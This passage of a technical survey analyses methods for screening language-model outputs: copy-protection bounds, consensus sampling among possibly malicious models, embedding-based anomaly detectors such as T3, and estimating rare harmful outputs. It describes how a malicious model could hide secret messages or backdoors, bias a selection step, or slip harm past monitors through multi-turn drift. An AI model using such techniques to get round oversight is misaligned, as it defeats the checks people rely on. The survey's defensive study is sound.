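The simplest way to combine the two models is to give each output the smaller of its two probabilities and rescale. Suppose each model outputs a different memorised work half the time and otherwise produces the same kind of ordinary text. Each memorised work has zero probability under the model that didn't memorise it, so the combined model produces only ordinary text.

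VALID is directly based on a second method, CP-k. CP-k draws an output from any model p and accepts it if the log ratio between p and each safe model is at most k. Otherwise it draws again until an output passes. The probability of any output is then at most 2^k/ν times its probability under each safe model, where ν is the share of draws that pass. Dividing by ν loosens the bound by a factor of two when half the draws pass, but by a factor of a million for a prompt where one draw in a million passes, and an attacker might look for such a prompt. VALID abstains if no output passes within T attempts, so its bound has the fixed factor T instead of 1/ν and doesn't depend on the prompt.

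The two methods also treat prompts differently. The safe models in CP-k receive the prompt, so if a user pastes in a protected text and asks for it back, they return it too, and the bound permits this. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since nobody blames a word processor for what a user pastes into it. The same behavior would be a serious gap in a screen for harmful text, because a prompt that manipulates the deployed model might manipulate the reference model too. Emde and colleagues avoid this by withholding the prompt from G, but that causes the errors about context described above.

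Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on small images. They added copies of two images to the training data until the copies made up about 2 percent of it, and the resulting model often reproduced them. With k at 500, CP-k rejected 3.5 percent of the model's images, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy. The log ratios formed two separate groups, and every image in the higher group was a copy.

The researchers estimate that a safe model would produce one particular picture with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so even multiplying that by 2⁵⁰⁰ leaves a probability far below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. A multiplicative bound works well against copying because a long, exact copy is almost impossible by accident. This is also why Anchored Decoding restrains copying better than it restrains bad advice.

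*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that near access-freeness can fail even for copyright. A model can satisfy the definition and still enable verbatim copying, because the definition gives no guarantee against a user who sends many prompts. The worked example for VALID has the same gap. The bound is about 10⁻¹⁴ for the ten-token tax-fraud answer, but 0.04², or 0.0016, for a two-token fragment. An attacker who found prompts that reached these bounds could collect all five fragments in about 3,000 attempts, while getting the whole answer at once would take about 10¹⁴.

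### Agreement among several models

VALID and CP-k both need a reference model that someone has reason to trust. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that at least s of several models are safe, though nobody knows which. The paper mainly addresses harms that no inspection of the output can reveal, such as a secret message encoded in an innocent text or a hidden weakness planted in computer code. Other models' probabilities may still reveal these harms, because a safe model would almost never write the exact text that contains them.

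With m models, consensus sampling works as follows:

1. Pick one of the models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability of y under all m models and sort the results from smallest, p₍₁₎(y), to largest, p₍ₘ₎(y).
3. Release y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all m:

$$\frac{\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_{(i)}(y)}.$$

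4. If y is not released, start again. After R failures, abstain.

In the following made-up case there are three models, s is 2, and model C is malicious.

| Output | Model A | Model B | Model C | Chance of release once drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 95% |
| Answer with a hidden message | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.60 | 0.0005% |

The chance of drawing an output is the average of the probabilities that all the models assign to it, which cancels the denominator in step 3. One attempt therefore releases the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of those probabilities. For the answer with the hidden message, this is one in a million, however high a probability model C assigns to it. Over R attempts, the chance of releasing that answer is at most R in a million.

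The same reasoning covers any set U of unsafe outputs. The system's risk q(U) is at most

$$q(U)\le R\cdot\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(U),$$

which is R times the average risk of the s safest models. Kalai and colleagues also show that the malicious models have very little control over the result. Their influence amounts to choosing one of R proposals from the safe models, or abstention. With R at 50, that is less than six bits of information, which leaves little room for a secret message.

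A limit of R times the safe models' risk is useful only when that risk is tiny. In a talk with the same title, Adam Kalai (2025) gave the example of current models that attackers can manipulate perhaps 5 percent of the time. Multiplying that risk by ten gives a limit of 50 percent, which is of little value as a guarantee. According to the paper, consensus sampling should also protect better against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone plants in a model, than against jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than m − s models. A single jailbreak prompt often works on many models at once, and they may then agree on a harmful answer, which consensus sampling would release.

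### When the models disagree

The algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, where R is the number of attempts and Z is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Z is 1 if all the models have the same distribution and 0 if they never produce the same outputs. When most of the models are safe, Z is at least the overlap between the safe models divided by s, the number of safe models. The overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the smallest probability that any safe model gives. Kalai and colleagues give an example with three models, two of which are safe and have an overlap of 0.2. Z is then at least 0.1, so the algorithm abstains at most 35 percent of the time with ten attempts and 0.5 percent with 50. Allowing 50 attempts also raises the limit on the algorithm's risk to 50 times the risk of the safe models.

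Long texts make this much harder, because harmless differences in style accumulate. Suppose two safe models choose between the same two synonyms, one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other the reverse. Their overlap is 0.2. After ten such choices it is about 0.002, although all the possible texts mean the same thing. If a third, malicious model gives no probability to any of these texts, the algorithm abstains about 96 percent of the time, even with 50 attempts. Kalai and colleagues accept that the overlap may be exponentially small in the length of the output for models not designed to agree, and mostly leave ways of increasing it to future work.

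When s is 1, the risk is at most R times that of the safest model, but one malicious model can make the system abstain on everything by assigning zero probability to every good answer.

### Replacing abstention with an answer

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, object that consensus sampling abstains too often to be practical and that malicious models can exploit it. If model C gives the ordinary answer a probability of zero instead of 0.22, the average of the two smallest values falls from 0.19 to 0.09, which makes the answer less likely to be released in each attempt. The limit on risk still holds, but the system gives fewer good answers.

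Their alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, runs the same R attempts and records every rejected candidate. If all the attempts fail, it shortlists up to s candidates that had the highest chances of release. It then adds up the m − s largest probabilities for each one and returns the candidate with the highest total, so it never abstains. Ignoring the smallest probabilities prevents a malicious model from blocking a good answer by giving it a low probability.

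*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* measured how often the final answer came from a safe model. The table's share for unsafe models is the remainder after subtracting those answers and abstentions.

| Setting and method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority, original | 20.39% | 7.82% | 71.79% |
| Unsafe minority, reliable | 82.88% | 17.12% | 0% |
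| Half unsafe, original | 15.83% | 11.65% | 72.52% |
| Half unsafe, reliable | 81.49% | 18.51% | 0% |
| Collusion, original | 1.45% | 15.60% | 82.95% |
| Collusion, reliable | 67.90% | 32.10% | 0% |

Averaged over the three settings, the share of requests answered by a safe model rose from 12.56 to 77.42 percent, and abstention fell from 75.75 percent to zero. Cui and colleagues present this as a large gain in safety. It is a gain for someone who has to use any answer they get, because about 23 percent of the new method's answers come from unsafe models, compared with 48 percent of the original's. But the share of all requests answered by an unsafe model roughly doubled, from 11.69 to 22.58 percent. This makes the new method worse as a screen, because a harmful answer may do far more damage than an abstention.

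These figures also provide little information about harmful text. The researchers built the safe models' distributions from the outputs of three Qwen models on two safety benchmarks, and simulated the unsafe models by altering those distributions. They deliberately did not judge whether any answer was harmful, so the figures count an innocuous answer from an unsafe model against the method and a harmful answer from a safe model in its favour.

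The theoretical guarantee has a gap where the method would be needed most. The proof limits the risk to R times the average risk of the safe models, plus a term for the cases in which every attempt fails:

$$q(U)\le R\cdot\mu(U)+(1-Z)^R\cdot\rho(U).$$

Here μ(U) is the average risk of the safe models, and ρ(U) is the chance that the final selection returns an unsafe answer. Cui and colleagues treat the last term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks as R grows. But (1 − Z)^R is also the original algorithm's abstention rate, which averaged about 76 percent in their own tests. At that rate, the final selection would decide about three answers in four, and the proof places no useful limit on the risk of those answers.

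The selection can release a harmful output. With three models and s at 2, it ranks the shortlist by each candidate's largest probability. Suppose R is 2 and the algorithm rejects both outputs from the earlier table. The ordinary answer then scores 0.22 and the answer with the hidden message scores 0.60, so the system releases the hidden message. More attempts would usually fill the shortlist with better candidates, but the original algorithm would have abstained. Cui and colleagues also describe a version that flips a coin after R failures to choose between abstaining and making the selection, which would keep about half of the original algorithm's abstentions.

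## Estimating support from distances between text embeddings

VALID screens whole completions by comparing two models. The simplest screen would train one reference model and reject any text to which it gives a low probability. But one model's probabilities are unreliable on their own, because generative models can give unfamiliar data a higher probability than their training data. Researchers first noticed this with images, and one of their remedies uses distances between examples instead of probabilities.

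### High likelihood for unfamiliar data

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained an image model called Glow on one collection of pictures and measured the likelihood it assigned to pictures from another. The table gives their results in bits per dimension, where a dimension is one number in the image file. A lower figure means the model assigns the image a higher likelihood.

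| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so a gap of about 1.07 bits in each adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore gives a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical photograph, and a rule that rejected improbable images would reject the photographs first. Two other kinds of model also gave house numbers a higher density than photographs. When Glow was trained on house numbers instead, it did not give photographs the higher density. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the problem as most likely when the unfamiliar data are "simpler" than the training data.

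Text can have the same problem. In the toy model from the first section, the tokens a, b and c have probabilities of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The most probable completion of 100 tokens is "a" repeated 100 times. It is about 1.6 quadrillion times as probable as any one ordinary completion with 71 a's, 26 b's and 3 c's, but the model would produce it only about once in 1.4 quadrillion attempts because there are so many ordinary completions. A filter that requires a minimum probability would accept it. A likelihood ratio reduces the problem, since simple text tends to be likely under both models.

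### The typical set

Information theory has a name for the outputs that a model usually produces. The typical set contains the sequences whose average surprise per token is close to the expected value:

$$\left|-\frac1N\log p(x_1,\dots,x_N)-H\right|\le\varepsilon,$$

where H is the entropy, or the average surprise, and ε is a small margin. In the toy model H is 1.03 bits per token. The string of a's averages only 0.50 bits, so it lies outside the typical set for any ε below 0.53. It is too probable to be typical.

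A bell curve in many dimensions behaves the same way. Its density is highest at the centre, but nearly all its samples lie in a thin shell about σ√d from it, where σ is the standard deviation in each dimension and d is the number of dimensions. For an image with 3,072 dimensions, the shell is about 55σ from the centre.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They compute the average surprise of a batch of new images and compare it with the average for the training images. If the two differ by more than a threshold, in either direction, the test flags the whole batch. They set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches from familiar images held out of training, so that the test flags about 1 percent of those batches.

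With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42 percent of batches of two house-number pictures and every batch of ten. It mostly failed on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs, where it flagged about 20 percent of batches of 150. It also failed with a model trained on pictures of clothing, which gave almost the same range of likelihoods to pictures of letters as to clothing. The test flagged only 1 percent of batches of 25 letters.

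This test is weakest when applied to one text at a time, as a screen for completions requires. It also compares only average surprise, so a harmful completion on any topic would pass if its average surprise matched that of ordinary text.

### Distance in place of probability

An encoder is a neural network that converts a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that often has about a thousand entries. It learns to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. If the numbers are treated as coordinates, each text is a point and a collection of reference texts is a cloud of points.

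Distances between embeddings can then be used to estimate probability density. If the fifth-nearest of 40,000 reference texts lies at a distance r from a new text, a ball of radius r around the new text holds roughly 5/40,000 of the reference distribution. When r is small, that share occupies a small volume, so the density is high. The ball might be very small for a question about resetting a password and much larger for one about tuning a hurdy-gurdy.

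This estimate doesn't depend on the exact wording. Replacing a word with a synonym, which made safe models disagree so badly in consensus sampling, should barely change a text's embedding. Unfortunately, a small edit that makes a text dangerous may barely change the embedding either.

Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to images in *Forte*. They suspected that earlier detectors had failed partly because the models responded to pixels rather than to what the pictures showed. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar item gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The typicality test scored 0.55 at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, while Forte scored up to 0.98.

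### How Trust the Typical works

*Trust The Typical*, or T3, extends Forte to text. Ganguly and colleagues fit it entirely to safe examples, in four steps:

1. Three encoders embed every text, and T3 scales each embedding to a length of 1.
2. Around each reference text, T3 draws a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the reference texts. The union of these balls is its estimate of the support.
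3. T3 computes four statistics for each new text under each encoder, which makes 12 numbers in all.
4. A density model fitted to the 12 numbers of safe texts gives the new text an anomaly score. One version (T3-GMM) uses a mixture of bell curves, and the other (T3-OCSVM) draws a boundary around most of the safe data.

Two of the statistics use the balls around the reference texts. Precision is 1 if the new text falls inside any of these balls and 0 otherwise. Density is the number of these balls that contain the new text, divided by k times the number of reference texts. The other two statistics use a ball around the new text, which reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch under test. Recall is the share of reference texts inside this ball, and coverage is 1 if the ball contains at least one reference text and 0 otherwise.

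Suppose that embeddings have a single coordinate, that k is 1 and that the reference texts lie at 0, 1, 2 and 4.

| New text | Others in the batch | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 3.4 and 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.4 and 3.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.4, 3.4 and 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The text at 9 looks more anomalous when another strange text lies beside it at 9.5. Its ball, which otherwise reaches as far as the reference text at 4, then shrinks and contains no reference text.

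In the Forte paper, Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that using recall and coverage makes the method a comparison of two samples. They argue that this is usually not a problem, because a real stream of inputs also mixes normal and abnormal items. But the proportions matter, because a benchmark may supply thousands of harmful texts that resemble one another, while a rare harmful completion would usually be the only one in its batch.

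T3 depends heavily on these two statistics. Its error rate on four tests was between 0.1 and 1.6 percent, but rose to between 21 and 35 percent when Ganguly and colleagues ran it without them, using only precision and density. They also tried the most direct method, plain distance to the nearest reference texts, which did worse than guessing on four of six collections of harmful requests. On BeaverTails its AUROC was 0.22, meaning that a harmful prompt usually scored as more normal than a safe one. Distances can evidently fail in the same way as likelihood.

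### Partial overlap in theory

T3's theory covers the case in which only some harmful text lies outside the safe support. If that share is α, then as the reference set grows,

$$\mathbb E[\text{precision}]\to 1-\alpha.$$

This is the source of the 30 percent example in the first section. Getting close to the limit may require a very large reference set. If embeddings filled all 1,024 dimensions, doubling the reference set would shrink the radius of the balls by less than a tenth of a percent.

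A second result applies when safe and harmful text have the same support but different densities. Let r(y) be the density of safe text at y divided by that of harmful text, and let λ be the number of reference texts divided by the number of test texts. For a test set made up of harmful text, average coverage tends to

$$1-\mathbb E\left[e^{-\lambda k\,r(y)}\right],$$

which is always lower than the value for safe text, 1 − e^(−λk). Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the statistics can tell the two distributions apart even when their supports coincide.

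Telling two distributions apart is much easier than judging a single text. If λk = 1, and half of the harmful texts lie where r is 0.5 and half where it is 1.5, average coverage is 0.585 for harmful text and 0.632 for safe text. This gap is easy to detect with thousands of texts on each side, but a coverage of 1 or 0 for one text is almost no evidence of whether that text is harmful.

### Results on toxic posts and harmful requests

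The paper's main measure is FPR@95. Ganguly and colleagues define it as the share of safe texts that a detector flags when it catches 95 percent of harmful ones, but their results fit the share of harmful texts that get through when the detector accepts 95 percent of safe ones. In one test with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, T3-GMM's figure is 22.17 percent, which matches 133 of the 600 toxic prompts but no whole number out of 1,500. In another, with 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, the figure of 4.35 percent matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but no whole number out of 250. The other results presumably use the same calculation.

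T3's headline figures are 2.0 percent on OffensEval and 3.5 percent on Davidson, two collections of offensive posts. If the reverse reading is right, T3 detects 98.0 and 96.5 percent of the harmful texts, respectively, at a false rejection rate of 5 percent. The following table gives the share of harmful texts missed at that rate.

| Collection | T3-OCSVM | DuoGuard | PolyGuard | Perspective API |
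|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 75.2% | 53.2% | 51.7% |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 61.7% | 22.2% | 10.7% |
| HatEval | 4.1% | 81.2% | 25.9% | 40.7% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16.7% | 91.1% | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| Civil Comments | 17.2% | 67.4% | 54.5% | 14.1% |
| HASOC | 18.6% | 82.3% | 52.1% | 40.6% |

Ganguly and colleagues report 75.2 and 61.7 percent for "the best baseline", but those figures belong to DuoGuard, and two other classifiers did better on both Davidson and Civil Comments. T3's advantage on Davidson is nearly eighteenfold over DuoGuard but about threefold over the Perspective API, which does slightly better than T3 on Civil Comments. T3 is still the best method on five of the six collections.

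T3 did much worse on requests for harmful help and attempts to manipulate a model. The better version of T3 for each dataset missed 15.8 percent of AdvBench, 45.4 percent of JailbreakBench, 58.5 percent of HarmBench, 59.0 percent of MaliciousInstruct, 78.5 percent of BeaverTails and 81.4 percent of XSTest. A version of Llama Guard missed 36.0 percent of HarmBench.

Results also varied with the encoder. With larger encoders, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, T3 missed between 28 and 41 percent of OffensEval. The paper gives no reason for the drop in performance.

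OR-Bench is a test of over-refusal, the habit of refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

| Detector | AUROC | Toxic prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.891 | 14.8% |
| T3-GMM | 0.911 | 22.2% |
| T3-OCSVM | 0.934 | 25.2% |
| DuoGuard | 0.931 | 43.5% |
| PolyGuard | 0.872 | 53.2% |

The last column measures how often each detector misses harmful prompts, because every detector is set to accept 95 percent of the harmless ones. Ganguly and colleagues nevertheless present these figures as a large reduction in over-refusal. For this test they also fitted T3 to 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless prompts, so we can't tell from the results how often T3 would reject such prompts if its reference set contained only everyday requests.

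### The cost of checking during generation

Ganguly and colleagues also built T3 into vLLM, a program that runs language models for many users at once, so that T3 could stop a completion partway through. It checked the text about every 20 tokens, in batches of 32 requests. With these checks, generating answers to 500 prompts took 6.44 seconds instead of 6.34, or 1.5 percent longer. For 5,000 prompts, the time rose from 38.0 to 40.3 seconds, or 6 percent. Checking finished texts took 60 to 156 milliseconds for batches of 8 to 64.

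The language model in these runs had only 125 million parameters, far fewer than the encoders checking it. The researchers chose it because fast generation is a harder test for the screen. The relative slowdown might be smaller with a large model, although a large model would leave less spare time on the chip. The reference set was also small, at 1,000 instructions. These runs measured only speed, not whether T3 would stop a harmful completion or how well recall and coverage work in a batch of 32.

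### Recognising harm or recognising the dataset

In the tests on toxic posts, the safe texts were instructions written for an AI assistant, while many of the harmful ones came from social media. A detector that flagged every social-media post would score very well without recognising any harm. Counting how many harmless posts T3 flags from the same collections would test for this, but the main tests did not use such posts as their safe texts.

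Forte can distinguish between datasets. Ganguly and colleagues used it to compare medical scans from two research collections, and it separated them almost perfectly. They attributed this to "batch effects", differences in how each study made its scans. This sensitivity can usefully warn a hospital that a model may not transfer, but it would inflate the score in a test of harm detection.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the problem in a different kind of detector, a classifier trained on both malicious and benign prompts. The prompts came from 18 datasets, 11 of which were either entirely malicious or entirely benign. The classifier's AUROC was 0.996 when its training data included examples from every dataset, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Another classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6 percent of the time. T3 is trained without harmful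 examples, so it cannot learn which datasets are malicious. But it does learn what its own reference datasets look like, and may score text from any other source as unusual.

Several of T3's results are easier to explain this way. Its AUROC reached about 0.9 with only 1,000 reference texts, which are probably too few to cover all acceptable requests but may be enough to learn what an instruction looks like. It missed under 1 percent of policy violations about code, but this test included no harmless requests from the same source. Its AUROC varied by less than 0.006 across 14 languages. Ganguly and colleagues take this as evidence that harm has the same geometric signature in every language, but a detector that recognised the source of the prompts would be just as consistent.

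WildGuardMix labels both harmful and harmless prompts, so it could have supplied both sides of a fairer comparison. Ganguly and colleagues used only part of it, as the harmful side, and again took the safe side from instruction collections. They also counted harmless prompts as harmful if the wording was adversarial. T3 still missed 36.6 percent of the human-labelled part. OR-Bench is closer to a fair test because both sides come from the same benchmark, and T3 missed 22 to 25 percent there.

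### Completions and matched pairs

Nearly all the texts in these tests were prompts or short posts. The only test of accuracy on completions used hh-rlhf, a dataset in which people chose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Ganguly and colleagues treated the chosen responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. No method did much better than guessing, with AUROCs of about 0.5. The embeddings of the two responses in a pair had a cosine similarity above 0.95, so they were less than 0.32 apart, while those of unrelated texts can be 1.4 apart.

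Ganguly and colleagues attribute this failure to the data, because some of the chosen responses contained toxic material such as lists of profanities. The objection is fair, since a chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one and may still be harmful. The failure is therefore weak evidence of how T3 would perform on properly labelled pairs, but T3 still has no successful accuracy test on completions.

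It also shows how much the method depends on a clean reference set, and T3's set may not have been clean. The main text lists three sources of safe examples, but an appendix adds hh-rlhf as a fourth, with each source supplying an equal share of the 40,000 examples. If the appendix is right, a quarter of the "safe" texts came from the collection that the paper says caused this failure. Classifiers such as Llama Guard would have been penalized for correctly flagging some of them.

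Results were more encouraging on HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful demands as a student's questions. With ordinary instructions as the reference, T3 caught 44 of 46 such prompts at a false rejection rate of 5 percent. This is good evidence that a polite, educational tone does not make a prompt typical. But all 46 came from one rewriting method, so T3 may have detected the style rather than the harm. Testing it on harmless questions rewritten in the same way would show whether it did.

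*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) includes a control of this kind. Its detector learns only from ordinary prompts, using the internal activations of small language models instead of a separate encoder. It perfectly separated harmful prompts from benign prompts with aggressive wording. For one family of models, it even scored the aggressive prompts as less anomalous than ordinary ones, so aggressive wording alone did not trigger it. This is better evidence than T3's main tests provide, but it again concerns prompts rather than completions. A difference in origin between the two sets of prompts could also produce perfect separation.

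A further difficulty in testing on completions is that language models and their monitors have often already seen the harms in public benchmarks. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and Laidlaw, 2026) therefore supplies a restricted training set along with test sets that cover both unusual prompts and unusual responses. The failures in the test sets are new to a monitor trained only on the restricted set.

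Even a perfect measure of unfamiliarity would not show whether an unfamiliar text was harmful. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system at the company Sangfor that looks for kinds of harm its safety filter has never learned, such as requests for help with gambling. These requests use ordinary wording, so detectors of odd phrasing miss them, but their meaning is far from the filter's training data. The system groups suspicious conversations into clusters, and people decide whether each cluster is a new harm, a harmless change in what users ask for, or noise. They review only clusters of at least 30 conversations, so they would never see a harmful output that appeared only once.

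## How many rare harmful outputs the screen can catch

A support-based screen can reject a harmful output that appears only once and that nobody anticipated. How many such outputs it rejects depends on where they lie. If p is the deployed model's distribution, A the allowed set and H the set of harmful outputs, the detection rate is

$$\Pr_{y\sim p}[\,y\notin A\mid y\in H\,]=1-\frac{p(A\cap H)}{p(H)}.$$

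This is the share of harmful probability that lies outside the allowed region, and it limits how much harmful text the screen can catch. In the earlier case, the limit was 30 percent. More reference data cannot raise it. The designer can raise it only by drawing A more tightly, which discards more benign text.

Redrawing after each rejection doesn't remove the harmful outputs inside A. If the screen rejects a share d of harmful outputs and a share f of benign ones, and the system redraws until an output passes, a small harmful rate h falls to about h(1 − d)/(1 − f). If h is one in 10,000, d is 75 percent and f is 3 percent, a service that gives a million answers a day would release about 26 harmful ones instead of 100.

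A support-based screen may also catch fewer harmful outputs than the best possible rule with the same false rejection rate. That rule rejects the outputs with the highest ratio of harmful probability to benign probability, while a support-based screen uses only the benign probability. The following made-up shares describe a medical chatbot.

| Kind of answer | Share of benign outputs | Share of harmful outputs |
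|---|---|---|
| Everyday answers | 96% | 35% |
| Advice about doses | 2% | 45% |
| Unusual text of every other sort | 2% | 20% |

The last row covers a vast range of texts, each very improbable, so a screen with a false rejection rate of 2 percent would reject that row and catch 20 percent of the harm. A rule fitted to examples of harm could instead reject the advice about doses and catch 45 percent with the same false rejection rate. The two would reject the same texts if harm were spread evenly over all possible texts.

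### Three kinds of harmful output

A support-based screen is well suited to catching harmful outputs that are unusual in form, such as abuse from a bank's help desk or an answer that starts with a stray symbol. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which a model rarely chose the token "IAA" but always ranked it among its ten most likely. Once the model sampled it, harmful text followed. Top-k sampling with k = 10 would keep this token, but a reference model trained on good answers would probably give it a very low probability.

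Other outputs are ordinary in form but harmful in content, like the fraudulent email in the first section. The rare harmful outputs of safety-trained models are often of this kind. Nazeri's team searched for harmful answers to a question about robbing banks, and the ones they printed first stressed that robbery is a serious crime, then described common methods. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) report a similar pattern in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. Most of the harmful answers that survived their filters either presented the material as education or analysis, or combined a disclaimer with usable guidance.

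A support-based screen catches such text only if the subject is missing from the reference data. A screen fitted to cooking questions would probably reject an essay on bank robbery, whatever its tone, but one fitted to a general assistant's answers, which include crime history and security lessons, might well accept it. The maximum share of harmful outputs a screen can catch is therefore higher for a narrow service than for a general one.

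The remaining outputs are harmful only in context, such as the tax chatbot's "Once a year" in answer to a question about how often to shower. A reference model that takes the prompt as input could catch some of them, but only if it had learned enough about the subject. Screening "Yes, that's fine" as an answer about combining two medicines requires medical knowledge of which medicines are safe together, not just a sense of which answers are typical. The harm may also depend on a whole conversation. Dutt and colleagues describe conversations that start as a lesson and narrow turn by turn towards operational detail, while each reply looks innocuous. A screen that checks one completion at a time can pass every reply in such a conversation.

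### Why plain sampling fails

Finding the most the screen could catch in a real system requires knowing what that system's rare harmful outputs look like and how probable they are. Ordinary training tends to leave some of these outputs possible. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model samples it. They trained a small model on one prompt with two-token answers, which let them calculate the total probability of swear words exactly. Standard methods reduced that probability quickly at first but made little further progress once bad answers had become rare.

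Counting these outputs takes a very large number of draws. If 10,000 draws contain no harmful answer, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the harmful rate runs from zero to about one in 2,700. Nazeri and colleagues stress the lower end, which stays at zero until a harmful answer appears. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that estimating a one-in-a-billion probability with a relative standard error of 10 percent takes about 100 billion draws.

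### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling draws from another model, q, that misbehaves more often, and corrects for the difference:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i),\qquad y_i\sim q,$$

where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000 under the deployed model and one in ten under q. In 500 draws from q it appears about 50 times, and each appearance counts as only a thousandth of a hit. The estimate is then 0.05/500, or one in 10,000, which is correct.

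Angell and colleagues built q by steering. They averaged a model's internal activations separately over safe and unsafe examples, then added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations as it generated text. To keep q close to the original model, they also blended the two models' token probabilities or switched back to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the settings using a tenth of their 313 harmful requests, then applied them to every request.

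With 1,000 samples per request, the method's estimates generally agreed with the results of 10,000 ordinary samples. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and its estimates are affected by the mistakes of the language model that judges which answers are harmful. The experiments covered single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering.

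The probabilities depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another language model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For a request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million in the original wording and 19 percent in the worst rewording. The estimates were still useful for predicting risk across many requests. If a share s of requests has a harm probability above some level, at least one of n new requests will exceed that level with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Estimates from 30 percent of the rewritten requests predicted the worst cases among the other 70 percent well.

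Importance sampling can mislead when q produces a narrower range of harmful outputs than the deployed model does. Suppose two harmful answers each have a probability of one in a million, and q raises one of them to 50 percent but leaves the other unchanged. If each estimate uses 1,000 draws from q, about 999 in every 1,000 estimates will be about half the true combined probability, and the remaining one will be about 500 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but a person who runs the method once will almost certainly understate the risk.

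Iterative unalignment, the method of Yang and colleagues, is designed to avoid this problem while reaching much rarer events. It builds q by training a small adjustment to the model's weights. One part of the training objective makes the event more likely, using a smooth stand-in such as the average log-probability of a target word. A KL penalty discourages q from concentrating on a few ways of producing the event, and the method adjusts the penalty's strength according to how uneven the importance weights are. Unlike steering, it can start without any examples of the event.

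The researchers tested it on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. The table gives some results for GPT-2 Small. "Samples" means the number needed for 95 percent of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. The last column also counts the training of q.

| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Samples from q | Plain cost divided by new cost |
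|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token within 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92.4 million | 1,103 | 949 |
| Three tokens in order within 10 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| Three tokens in any order within 10 | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Three common tokens in order within 10 | 2.59 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |

With training included, the method took about 59 times as much computation as plain sampling for the common event in the last row, so it is worth using only for very rare events. Yang and colleagues chose to measure the presence of tokens and a word-counting profanity score because they could check the true probabilities independently. They did not estimate the probability of text that a person or a capable model would judge harmful. They warn that a stand-in that misses some of the ways the event can happen can cause severe underestimates, and that the penalty cannot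 correct this. A good stand-in may be hard to find for harmful text in ordinary wording.

Logit path extrapolation estimates how often a model complies with a harmful request, without using importance weights. A 2026 test used Qwen 3 4B and a copy of it with the internal direction for refusal removed. The method mixes the two models' token scores in varying proportions and measures the compliance rate of each mixture. The logarithm of that rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's share grows. Extending the line to a 100 percent share gives an estimate for the original model.

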